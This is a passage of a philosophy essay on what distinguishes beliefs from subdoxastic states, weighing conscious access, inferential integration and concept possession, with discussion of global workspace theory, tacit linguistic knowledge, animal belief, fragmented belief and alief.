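| Inaccessible | A man's repressed belief that his father despised him (doubtful) | The state that registers retinal disparity |

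The two undisputed cases are states that are both conscious and available to all reasoning, and states that are neither. Stich gives examples of both kinds of state with only one of these properties, but neither example is secure. If Hess's men would have formed a new belief when asked about the pupils, as Stich thinks, then what they reported wouldn't have been the isolated state.

The Müller-Lyer lines don't give us a better example of a state that is accessible but isolated. A woman who has measured them can tell us that one line looks longer, although she doesn't use this to work out how much ink each line would need. She is reporting her belief about how the lines *look*, and she can reason from that as freely as from any other belief. She may conclude, for example, that her eyes are working normally. Her visual system represents one line as *being* longer, but if we ask her whether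 it is, she says no.

It is hard to find a state that fits this part of the table. Once a person has sincerely told us that the pupils are larger, and understood what she was saying, she can reason from her own statement. Even if an isolated state produced her answer, she now has a belief with the same content.

The repressed belief raises the opposite problem. Suppose the man's state could combine with almost any of his beliefs. He believes that if his father despised him, the right answer to "Did your father despise you?" is yes, so he should conclude that the right answer is yes. Since he sincerely says no, something must be preventing the inference. It would have to prevent many others too, because he could reach the same answer through many different intermediate steps. A mechanism that keeps a state out of everything a person can report therefore also has to keep it out of much of his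 reasoning.

This argument doesn't rule out repression. A repressed belief might influence only a few of the man's conclusions, such as that his boss dislikes him. He might also have a second set of beliefs that combine freely with one another but never with those he can report. In both cases, though, the connections to his ordinary beliefs are restricted, so neither is an example of the fully integrated but inaccessible state that Fodor needs.

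### Why access and integration go together

If Fodor's explanation is right, the two properties coincide because psychologists have studied a biased sample, and exceptions should turn up once they study central thinking. In the four decades since, psychologists have looked for exceptions, but the hidden premises they tested have not behaved much like beliefs. However, these experiments used faint stimuli that lasted a fraction of a second, whereas Fodor was thinking of states that have guided a person's reasoning for years. A hidden word might fail to combine with other beliefs because it is weak rather than because it is unconscious.

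The case of the repressed belief is a better reason to doubt that a wider sample would help. If a premise could combine with all of a person's beliefs, it could combine with her beliefs about how to answer questions, so she could report it. Studying central thinking might well uncover more rules like modus ponens, such as a habit of preferring simple explanations. People would follow these rules unconsciously in every subject, but they couldn't state them or use them as premises.

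Stich suspected a common mechanism, and global workspace theory describes one. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. The brain contains many specialised processes that work at the same time, mostly without communicating. Baars suggested that they share a workspace of very limited capacity, and that whatever enters it becomes available to all of them at once. Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a neural version in 1998, in which neurons with long fibres connect distant parts of the brain, and information becomes conscious when these neurons sustain and broadcast it.

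When somebody asks the woman whether the chemist's has closed, her belief enters the workspace. The processes that control speech can then report it, and those involved in memory, planning and reasoning can use it. Access and integration go together because both depend on broadcasting. A standing belief only has to be able to enter the workspace, which is why people can have thousands of beliefs although the workspace holds very little at a time.

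Fodor's modules would explain why binocular disparity never becomes available to general reasoning, but not why a word we could ordinarily read is also unavailable when it appears between visual masks. Workspace theory can explain both. The neurons that register disparity may lack suitable connections to the workspace, and the masks may cut off the word's signal before it can enter the workspace.

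Evidence for the theory comes largely from comparing brain activity when people do and don't see the same stimulus. In 2001 Dehaene and colleagues flashed words for 29 milliseconds. Hidden words activated visual areas involved in reading, while visible words activated those areas much more strongly, along with areas at the front and sides of the brain. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene varied the delay between a digit and its mask. Early activity increased gradually with the delay, but activity from about 270 milliseconds onwards jumped at roughly the delay where people began to report seeing the digit. The theory predicts this jump because it holds that information either enters the workspace or doesn't.

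Some of this late activity may come from reporting. Michael Cohen and colleagues found in 2020 that one late brain wave, which researchers had often treated as a sign of consciousness, disappeared when people saw pictures but had no task involving them. This is a serious problem for anyone using the wave to explain what it is like to see something, but a less serious one for Stich's question, which is why the things people can report are also the things they can reason with.

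A more direct test is whether people can pass the result of one unconscious operation to another. Tal and Mudrik describe an experiment in which Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene asked people to add 2 to a hidden digit, or subtract 2 from it, and compare the result with 5. People could carry out one elementary operation on a hidden digit but couldn't chain two. We would expect this if a process needs the workspace to pass its results to another. The result for modus ponens with a hidden premise fits less easily, though the students in that experiment were conscious of the conditional and needed only one step.

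The largest recent test of the theory had mixed results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published recordings of brain activity from 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, because the workspace would have to update its contents. The researchers mostly didn't find it. They could tell from frontal activity what category of thing a person was looking at, but not other details she was presumably conscious of, such as which way a face was turned. So the neural theory may be wrong about where the workspace is or when it is active. The results bear less on Baars's more general idea that report and flexible reasoning depend on a common stage.

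That idea can also accommodate modus ponens. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), Dehaene distinguishes information that neurons carry by being active from information stored in the connections between them, and he argues that only active information can enter the workspace. If the connections between a person's neurons make her infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", the rule can act on anything in the workspace without ever entering it. She would then be unable to report the rule or use it as a premise, because it isn't in the workspace, even though she relies on it whatever she is thinking about.

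## Is it conscious access, inference or concepts that makes a state a belief?

People can both report their ordinary beliefs and reason freely from them. If both abilities depend on the same stage of processing, we can't use ordinary cases to determine which one makes a state a belief. Philosophers who want to choose between them have had to imagine minds in which a state allows one without the other. Others think the concepts that a believer must have are what make a state a belief.

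### Rational requirements and conscious judgment

A woman who believes both that the chemist's has closed and that it is open has made a mistake and should give up one of these beliefs. Now suppose her language system stores a principle of syntax, and a bad textbook convinces her that the principle is false. Her belief contradicts the stored state, but we wouldn't call her irrational. Declan Smithies builds an argument on this contrast in his 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. He says norms of rationality require a person's beliefs, but not her subdoxastic states, to be logically or probabilistically coherent.

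Smithies thinks some psychological difference must explain this difference in norms, and he proposes phenomenal consciousness, or how a state feels. People keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep, so a belief isn't itself an experience. But someone who believes that *p* is disposed to have an experience of judging that *p* when she considers the question, and her judgment expresses her belief. A linguist who works out rule *r* will also judge that *r*, but her judgment only coincides with the state in her language system and doesn't express it.

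Smithies's requirement is stronger than Stich's, which leaves the nature of awareness open. A creature that had no experiences but could report whatever it took to be true would fail Smithies's test, though it might pass one based on report.

Inferential integration is the obvious rival explanation of the norms, so Smithies compares the two explanations using two imaginary cases. Both concern a woman who mentally represents a syntactic principle *p* and believes that if *p*, then Chomsky is mistaken.

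In one case, her representation is accessible but isolated, so she is disposed to judge that *p* but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational, since anyone who accepts a conditional and is disposed to judge that its "if" part is true is committed to its "then" part. He concludes that her representation is a belief, because it creates a rational commitment.

In the other case, her representation is integrated but inaccessible. She is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that *p*. Smithies finds this irrational too, because someone who isn't disposed to judge that *p* should, other things being equal, not draw that conclusion. So the representation doesn't commit her to inferring anything, and he counts it as subdoxastic.

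Someone who favours integration can agree that the woman with the accessible representation is irrational. Once she judges that *p*, she believes that *p*, and that belief commits her to the conclusion about Chomsky. It doesn't follow that the stored representation was already a belief. On Stich's account, Hess's men also formed a new belief when somebody asked about the pupils. Smithies could answer that her judgment expresses the stored state instead of replacing it. But then he needs a way to tell whether a judgment expresses a stored state or just coincides with it, without already knowing which states are beliefs. The representation also can't be too isolated from inference. If she could draw no conclusion from *p*, not even that people who deny it are wrong, we might suspect that a sentence was just running through her head.

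The verdict on the inaccessible representation is more doubtful. If the representation is a belief, she has two beliefs that together support a conclusion, and she draws it, as a rational person should. Her only defect is then that she can't tell us, or herself, what she thinks about *p*. The rule that she should refrain from drawing the conclusion is plausible for ordinary people because, if they aren't disposed to judge that *p*, this is normally good evidence that they don't believe it. But the dispute is about whether this is also evidence in her case. I think the case will persuade only readers who already take access to be necessary for rational belief.

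The case also shares a difficulty with the repressed belief. If her representation were fully integrated, she would be able to report it, just as the man would have been able to report his belief. Her representation can therefore be only partly integrated, and then Stich's criterion doesn't clearly count it as a belief either.

Smithies has a further argument for the principle behind his verdicts. He says a belief can justify other beliefs only if it also justifies its owner in thinking that she has it. Without that restriction, he argues, a person might have justification to believe "The path is safe, and I have no justification to believe that the path is safe", which nobody can have justification to believe. The sentence is certainly odd, but philosophers who think justification comes from reliable processes can explain the oddity without mentioning consciousness, because good evidence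 that we lack justification for a belief tends to take away whatever justification we had.

### Holding something true

Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on norms. They hold that to believe something is to take it to be true, which they call endorsing it. They ask what endorsement could be if it doesn't involve a disposition to judge consciously.

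Endorsement isn't just representing the world as being a certain way, because a visual system represents the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even when the person knows they are equal. Nor is it a disposition to act. They borrow an example from the philosopher William Alston, in which a commander with no reliable reports assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives orders accordingly. He may behave exactly like someone who believes it. Endorsement isn't a disposition to draw conclusions either, they argue, since someone who merely wants to know what follows from a claim will draw the same conclusions from it as someone who accepts it.

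That leaves conscious judgment. They add that it makes little sense to say a person takes *p* to be true if *p* would never seem true to her, however alert she was and however carefully she considered it.

I think Overgaard and Salice dismiss inference too quickly. A detective who supposes that the butler had the key concludes that if he had it, he could have got into the study. A detective who believes it concludes that the butler could have got in, and checks the study for fingerprints. Belief therefore differs from supposition in what people do with the conclusion, and we can describe this difference without saying how anything seems to the detective. They might object that this explains endorsement by endorsement, because the believing detective has endorsed his conclusion. But accounts of this type usually define mental states together, by how they affect one another and behaviour, so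 some circularity is expected.

In a note, Overgaard and Salice also question whether integration is a separate criterion. They see no reason in principle why subdoxastic states couldn't have elaborate inferential connections. Stich had allowed for such connections within a special-purpose system. His claim was about inferential connections with beliefs, and Dora's rule has hardly any of those.

Repression is a problem for the view that beliefs must be consciously accessible. Overgaard and Salice compare a repressed belief to a fragile glass with packing inside it. The glass remains fragile even though the packing stops it from breaking when struck. Similarly, a man may remain disposed to judge that his father despised him even if something stops him from making that judgment. If repression instead removed the disposition whenever he thought about his father, they would say he lacked the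 belief at those moments. That is consistent, but it is odd to say that he loses a belief each time he considers whether it is true.

### Belief as a role in processing

Some philosophers would reject the demand for one decisive feature. According to Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will tend to say so if asked, to go there when she wants a Manhattan, and to feel disappointed if she finds only rye. This dispositional account allows for people who only partly believe something, as in Schwitzgebel's example of a mother who says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home with red eyes. On this account, access and inference both count towards belief, but neither is decisive. Dora speaks as though she accepted *r*, but she has so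 few of the other dispositions that she scarcely believes it.

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that dispositionalism describes believers without explaining them. They defend representationalism, on which a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, something like a sentence in the head. On their view, the same representation can figure in a hope, a doubt or a belief, and it counts as a belief because of how the mind acquires, stores, changes and uses it. They want cognitive science, not everyday opinion, to discover how beliefs function in these ways.

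Their simplest evidence comes from sorting playing cards. People are quicker and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though both instructions select the same cards. If people given the second instruction have a belief about the task that contains two negations, they have extra work to do on each card. A dispositionalist can say that these people are disposed to be slower, but has to explain why they have that disposition.

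The argument from inference bears more directly on Stich. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that if beliefs are structured representations the mind can operate on, it is easy to understand how they cause further beliefs by modus ponens. They think inferential promiscuity is as good a candidate as any for part of the nature of belief.

Conscious access is not part of this role. On their view, a man can sincerely affirm that the races are equal and also have a racist belief that makes him cross the street, because his mind stores the two separately and uses only the egalitarian one in speech. But they need promiscuity to exclude Dora's rule, which is also a stored representation that affects what she does. If the racist representation affects only things like where the man walks, it isn't very promiscuous either. If they require less promiscuity to count the racist representation as a belief,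 they have to explain why the rule still doesn't qualify.

Reverberi and colleagues' experiment with hidden numbers is cited as evidence that unconscious inference follows logical form, but it found the effect for only one form of inference.

Defining belief by scientific generalisations also makes the definition depend on whether those generalisations are true. Several of these generalisations come from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students turn pegs for a long time, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie, so they changed their opinion to feel better about it.

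In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues tested a related procedure on almost 5,000 students in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards what they had written, but they moved about as much when they had no choice as when researchers stressed that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change when people feel responsible. People might well have beliefs even if nothing in the theory were true, so such generalisations are better treated as discoveries about human beliefs than as part of what makes a state a belief, and inferential promiscuity is a stronger candidate for that role.

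### Chomsky on knowing a grammar

Chomsky thought that consciousness makes no important difference to whether a speaker knows her grammar. In *Rules and Representations* (1980) he used "cognize" for a relation that has the structure and character of knowledge but may be inaccessible to consciousness. Speakers cognize both the particular facts about their language that they consciously know and the rules that explain those facts.

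One of Chomsky's reasons is that the conscious and unconscious parts belong to a single explanation. English speakers know, and can report, that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that nobody can talk to John, while "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" means that John won't talk to Bill. On Chomsky's theory, both facts follow from the same stored system, and he saw no point in putting the facts and the system into different categories just because speakers are aware only of the facts. He also observed that if a speaker became aware of the rules she cognizes, we would readily say that she knows them.

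Chomsky also denied that a speaker's grammar is just an ability to speak. A person may lose the ability after an injury and regain it when the effects wear off, without relearning the language. Something must have remained while the ability was gone, and he took it to be the person's knowledge of the language.

These are good reasons to have a word for what the states share, but they don't show that the rules are beliefs, and Chomsky doesn't need them to be. When we imagine the speaker becoming conscious of her rules, we also change their role in her reasoning, because she can now use them to argue with a linguist.

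Chomsky has a possible reply to Stich's test, which Waights Hickman develops in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*. In 1986 Chomsky distinguished knowing that R from knowing that R is a rule of one's language. A speaker may know R in the way she knows her grammar without knowing that there is any such rule. Waights Hickman argues that the conditional belief in Stich's example is that if R *is a rule of the language*, then Chomsky is mistaken. Dora's stored rule doesn't supply the premise that R is a rule of the language, so we shouldn't expect her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

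This may be right about grammar, where it is unclear what believing a rule could be except believing that it is a rule. But it doesn't help with binocular disparity. The viewer's visual state represents that one dot is displaced relative to another, and the belief that would let her reason from this is also about the dots. She still can't draw the inference, even though there is no second proposition, about the rules of her visual system, to confuse it with.

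Waights Hickman also considers whether inaccessibility might explain isolation. The philosopher Jonathan Knowles thought that speakers can't reason freely with their linguistic knowledge because it is so far from consciousness. Gurpreet Rattan replied that unconscious attitudes can enter into inferences. For example, an unconscious belief that women are hysterical may lead a man to think that a particular woman's complaint of harassment is exaggerated.

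Waights Hickman answers with the example of a man whose analyst has suggested that he unconsciously believes women are hysterical. The man accepts that if he has this belief, his analyst is right, but he won't conclude that his analyst is right while the belief stays unconscious. However, that conditional is about whether he *has* the belief, and he could fail to draw the conclusion simply because he doesn't know his own mind. A closer parallel to Dora's case would be the conditional that if women are hysterical, his newspaper is right. If Rattan is correct, the man might find himself agreeing with the newspaper, but nobody expects Dora to find herself disagreeing with Chomsky. So inaccessibility probably doesn't fully explain why Dora's state is isolated.

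Thomas Nagel proposed an intermediate position in 1969. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a speaker knows a rule unconsciously if, on hearing it stated, she could recognise it "from the inside" as something she had known all along. It wouldn't be enough for her to observe her own speech and decide that the rule fits. Stich doubted in 1971 that people could recognise most of the rules linguists propose in this way, because the rules are too abstract and technical. Nagel's condition would at best divide the rules of a grammar into those speakers know and those they don't.

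### A rat and a poisoned food

Gareth Evans distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states by the variety of things a person can do with a belief. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he discussed a rat that becomes ill after eating a poisoned food and avoids it from then on. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, quotes Crispin Wright's version of Evans's contrast. A man who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it as the rat does, but he may also keep it from his family, serve it to them, eat a little more of it each day to build up resistance, take a small amount to get out of an obligation, or take a large amount to kill himself. What he does depends on what else he believes and wants, whereas the rat's state leads only to avoidance.

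Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge resembles the rat's state in this respect. She uses it only to speak and to understand others, and it doesn't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones. He added that she needn't have the concepts a linguist uses to describe it.

Gareth Evans stated a condition on having concepts in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which he called the generality constraint. If a person can think that *a* is F, she must be able to think that *a* is G for any property G of which she has a conception, and that *b* is F for any object *b* that she can think about. For example, someone who can think that the lorry is red and that the bridge is high must also be able to think that the lorry is high and that the bridge is red. These thoughts needn't be true or sensible. The idea is that her grasp of "red" is a single ability that she uses whenever she thinks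 of something as red.

In an English question, the auxiliary verb comes before the subject, as in "Has she left?" Someone who believes this can also think that auxiliary verbs are short, that Latin has fewer of them, and that her daughter finds them boring. The corresponding state in a child's language system helps her to ask questions correctly, but it doesn't enable her to think any of these things, so it doesn't satisfy the constraint.

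The constraint differs from Stich's inferential promiscuity because it concerns the thoughts a person can have, whether or not she believes them. She can wonder whether Latin has auxiliary verbs, hope that they won't be in the exam, or suppose for the sake of argument that they don't exist. A state could fail to provide the concepts for such thoughts even if we knew nothing about the inferences it enters into.

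Waights Hickman objects that Evans underestimates how much speakers can do with what they know about meaning. She imagines two bilingual friends at a table with two people who speak only English. One friend wants to arrange to buy a present for someone at the table, so she suggests going to the market to look for a "regalo", the Spanish word for a gift. The friend combines her knowledge of the word with her beliefs about who will understand it and her wish not to seem rude. Waights Hickman grants that people use such knowledge only in dealing with language, but points out that knowing how to checkmate with two bishops is likewise useful mainly in chess, because of what that knowledge is about.

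This is a good objection to treating all knowledge of meaning as insulated. But the friend could say what "regalo" means if asked, so this knowledge seems to be an ordinary belief. The example gives us no reason to think that the rule about auxiliary verbs has similar uses.

### Davies on content without concepts

In *Tacit Knowledge and Subdoxastic States* (1989), Martin Davies looked for a principled way to draw Stich's distinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that tacit knowledge, unlike ordinary knowledge, is closed to consciousness, is inferentially isolated, and involves concepts that the person has only tacitly. He thought Stich's criteria were roughly right but incomplete. The access criterion has trouble with beliefs that are blocked from consciousness, and inferential isolation is a matter of degree, so we still need to know why beliefs are as integrated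 as they are.

Davies proposes that beliefs have conceptual content and subdoxastic states have nonconceptual content. A person can't believe that a dot is five arcseconds nearer her nose than its partner unless she has some idea of what an arcsecond is, but her visual system can represent this even if she has no idea. His proposal also helps explain integration. If a person uses the same ability in all her thoughts about dots, her belief about this dot and her belief about all dots have something in common, which lets her combine them in an inference.

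Dora seems to be a counterexample, because she understands *r* well enough to believe a conditional about it. Davies can reply that only her belief about *r* uses her concepts. Her stored state doesn't depend on her understanding, since it represented *r* when she was four and would still do so if she forgot all the linguistics she had learned.

If the speaker's concepts don't determine what such a state represents, something else must. Evans proposed that tacit knowledge is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom in a theory of the language. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, describes these as dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and says that on this view the right theory must match the structure of the physical states underlying these dispositions.

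In the Space of Reasons illustrates this with a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory lists what each sentence means. Another has an axiom for each name, an axiom for each predicate and one rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so nobody could tell from a speaker's understanding alone which one her mind uses. But if an injury destroyed a single item, a speaker with the list would lose one sentence, while a speaker who lost the axiom for a name would lose all ten sentences that contain it. Someone with the axioms could also learn a new name from one sentence and at once understand nine others.

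Davies described a problem case in which a speaker stores the 100 meanings separately, in a square grid of memory cells. Each row and each column depends on its own nutrient. If a nutrient runs out, she loses ten related sentences, just as if she had lost an axiom. Davies argues that the nutrients have nothing to do with the information in the cells, and he added a test based on revision. If the speaker changes her mind about a word in one sentence, her understanding of the other sentences with that word should change too. The blog's author doubts that even passing this test turns a causal pattern into information, and denies that tacit knowledge is any form of knowledge.

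A bigger problem for Davies is that a subdoxastic system may have a limited generality of its own. A language system that represents auxiliary verbs presumably uses the same category in questions, negatives such as "She hasn't left" and many other constructions. If we call this category a concept, but one that the system can combine only with other grammatical categories, the difference from belief is again one of range. Davies can say that the *person* lacks the concept, since the system's category contributes nothing to what she can wonder, hope or suppose. That is a real difference, but it is close to saying that the rest of her mind can't use the state. Stich's isolation and Davies's concepts therefore seem to me less independent of each other than access and isolation are.

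### Infants, animals and beings without experience

Stich's test of report applies to normal adults and can't show whether creatures that can't talk have beliefs. Phenomenal access could apply more widely. Smithies says that birds and other animals can gain knowledge from conscious perception, and Overgaard and Salice find it plausible that animals and infants have thoughts without words. On these views, a baby believes that her toy is under the cloth only if it can consciously seem true to her that the toy is there. It is hard to know what behaviour would show whether it can.

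The inferential account is easier to test. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, with no lever present. When the lever returned and no longer delivered anything, these rats pressed it less than rats that had become ill after eating the free food. They had apparently combined what they had learned about the food with what they had learned about the lever. This is a little more than Evans's rat does, which may merely be disposed to avoid something. If integration is a matter of degree, Adams and Dickinson's rats are some way towards belief.

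As Evans stated it, his constraint does not automatically exclude rats and infants. It requires a thinker to be able to combine a concept only with the other concepts she has, and a creature with few concepts has few combinations to manage. Carruthers argued in 2009 that even this is too strict, and that a creature need only be able to combine each concept with some of its others, which he thought honeybees could do.

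The three answers disagree most about a being with no experience. Smithies considers zombies, imaginary creatures that process information but aren't conscious. In his view, they have mental representations but not beliefs. Instead they have what he calls "z-liefs", which can't give them knowledge of the world. On an inferential account, a zombie whose states combined in inference as ours do would have beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum should agree, although their generalisation that contrary evidence causes felt discomfort couldn't be true of a zombie. Davies's proposal leaves the question open unless having concepts requires experience.

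Overgaard and Salice apply their argument to companies and other groups, which some philosophers think have beliefs of their own without being conscious. They reply that if a group's state can be a belief just because it represents something, has suitable effects and enters into some inferences, then individual people's subdoxastic states should be beliefs too. That is a problem for anyone who requires so little of a belief. But a company's official view that its warehouse is unsafe can combine with its views about insurance, wages and the law, while Dora's rule can't combine with her view of Chomsky. So someone who requires integration can say that the company has a belief and Dora's language system doesn't.

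## Are ordinary human beliefs integrated enough?

If we deny that Dora believes rule *r* because it can't combine with her other views, we are assuming that her real beliefs can combine. Yet people often fail to combine things they know. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, retells a friend's story about a thunderstorm that cut off the electricity while he was watching a film on television. Since he couldn't keep watching, the friend went upstairs to check his email on the computer. He knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, and he felt foolish when the computer wouldn't start.

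If such lapses are common, ordinary beliefs may be less integrated than Stich supposed, and the contrast with subdoxastic states may be weaker.

### Lewis's street and railway

David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Even if the street and the railway were each turned 20 degrees toward the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

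Egan describes how a person with these beliefs might behave. If you stop him on Nassau Street and ask which way is north, he points across the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the track. When he walks from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving, as if the two were parallel. He has all these dispositions at once, so we can't explain them by saying he changes his mind on the way to the station, and no single map would account for everything he does.

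Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him on different occasions. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, the other contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. He believed each of the three things but not all three together, because no fragment contained them all. For the same reason, a person may fail to draw a conclusion from two premises that belong to different fragments.

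When the fragments came together, Lewis immediately changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. His beliefs had always been able to affect one another, although for some time they hadn't. By contrast, Dora can think about her conditional belief for as long as she likes without her stored rule contributing to her reasoning.

### Beliefs in separate stores

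Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that people have several compartmentalised systems of belief, which drive different parts of their behaviour in different contexts. In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Bendaña and Mandelbaum turn this idea into a hypothesis about memory. They propose that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores and normally revises one store at a time. On their hypothesis, the mind may keep copies of the same belief in several stores, and it removes contradictions within a store but not automatically between stores.

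Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest how a person finds what she has stored. Suppose she learns the word "pusillanimous" on her first visit to a café. Her mind opens a new store with the café as its heading and puts the word there, so a reminder of the café will help her recall it. If two stores with conflicting contents become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief disappears or moves elsewhere. They admit that this last part is speculative.

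Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. If a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then hears the bell without food in another room until it stops salivating, it may start salivating at the bell again when it returns to the first room. This would make sense if the dog had opened a new store of information in the second room and left the first store unchanged. But the dog may have learned only an association between bell and food, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about beliefs.

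An experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) bears more directly on the question. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where it began, and the next said there weren't. Ten minutes later, participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 90 per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas somewhere in their answers, though more than 90 per cent remembered the correction. They conclude that participants believed both messages and drew on one or the other depending on the question.

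This conclusion assumes, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum openly state, that any state a person relies on in a non-hypothetical inference is a belief. Harman needed a similar principle, which Stich rejected. A simpler explanation may be that participants mentioned the paint and gas to complete the story, because they had read about no other cause. Johnson and Seifert found that people referred to the paint and gas less when the correction supplied another cause.

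A third line of evidence comes from guessing. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, and the advantage was larger when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people consulted a different store each time. Vul and Pashler instead proposed that a person has in mind a range of answers she considers more or less likely and that each guess is a sample from this range, which would require only one store.

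Repetition also affects what people accept. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that reading "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made people more inclined to judge the sentence true, even when they knew the skirt was called a kilt. For Bendaña and Mandelbaum, this is evidence of inconsistent beliefs. But a reader might judge the sentence by how familiar it feels, without recalling what she knows about kilts. She would then have made the same kind of mistake as the man in the power cut, who didn't need a second, contrary belief about electricity to go upstairs.

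The evidence therefore supports selective access better than it supports separate stores. Norby makes a related objection in *Against fragmentation*, arguing that talk of fragments doesn't pick out anything psychological in the cases where philosophers usually invoke it. If we say that Lewis consulted one fragment on the street and another on the train, we may only be redescribing where he pointed. Bendaña and Mandelbaum try to avoid this by making predictions about memory, but they also say they see no important difference between two stores that a person can open only one at a time and a single store of which she can read only half. They suspect that the truth lies between complete fragmentation and a single web of beliefs.

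### How fragments differ from modules

A module's limits are permanent and tied to its subject, whereas a fragment can contain beliefs about any subject. The store of beliefs that is active in the café might include a new word, the price of the coffee and a remark about migrating birds, and the person can use all of these in ordinary reasoning while the store is active. So someone can accept that beliefs are fragmented without accepting that modules do all our thinking.

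The comparison shows that a state can be "integrated" in two senses. It may be able to combine with a wide range of beliefs, or it may combine with them easily at a particular moment. Lewis's belief about the railway could combine with a wide range of beliefs, but it didn't combine with his belief about the street until something brought the two together. Dora's rule can only ever combine with a narrow range. Fragmentation makes beliefs combine less easily, while Stich's distinction depends mainly on the range of beliefs a state can combine with.

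We can test whether a failure is one of range or of ease by giving the person a reminder. A blank screen was enough to remind the man in the power cut. But some reminders contain the information we are testing for. Egan imagines a woman called Lucille who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks her whether it was Gretl. A sceptic could say that the question gave her the belief, just as a textbook would give Dora the belief that *r*.

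Offering Lucille several names would test whether she had the information all along. If she did, she would pick out Gretl more reliably than someone who has never seen the film or heard of the family. Dora presumably couldn't choose between *r* and a false rule of similar complexity, except by trying both on sentences as a linguist would.

People can fail to draw an inference even when their beliefs aren't kept in separate stores. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that looks at how people process their representations. For example, a man may have both factors of a long multiplication in front of him and not know the product. His beliefs about the numbers aren't isolated from each other, but he hasn't yet worked out the answer.

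### Acting against what one says

A harder case for integration is a person who keeps the relevant belief in mind but acts as though she believed the opposite. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) begins with a glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A visitor may sincerely say that the glass will hold her and still tremble as she steps onto it.

Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an *alief*. It combines a representation, a feeling and a tendency to act, linked by association, so the sight of the drop brings fear and an urge to get back to the rim. The visitor's surroundings can trigger the alief directly, whereas a belief that the glass was unsafe would make her leave only in combination with a desire, such as the desire to stay alive.

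Her trembling doesn't show that she also believes the glass will break. She presumably believes that if it is about to break, somebody should get the children off. If she believed that it was about to break, she would probably conclude that the children were in danger and shout a warning. Instead she grips the rail and lets them run ahead. Whatever makes her tremble affects much less of her reasoning and behavior than that belief would.

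*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also discusses Ben, who hears that roadworks have closed his usual bridge. He tells people that he will take another route to work, but the next morning he sets off towards the bridge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain a similar case as a failure to access a stored belief. That explanation seems right for Ben, because a reminder from a passenger would make him turn round. By contrast, a visitor on the walkway may go on trembling while an engineer explains the strength of the glass.

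*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that we shouldn't reserve the word "belief" for what people say and consciously judge. Intellectualists hold that only these states are sophisticated enough to count as beliefs, and one proposed measure of sophistication is sensitivity to evidence. But what people say is often insensitive to evidence. A teenager may revise his opinion about the job market when his friends tell him it has changed, but not when his parents do. A man may defend eating meat whatever he reads about slaughterhouses, and change his mind only when he visits one.

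Conversely, a baseball fielder can't say where the ball will land, but he watches it and runs to the right place. His movements respond to visual evidence that doesn't affect what he can tell us. Reflection doesn't always help, either. In an experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999), basketball experts who analysed their reasons before predicting results were less accurate than those who didn't.

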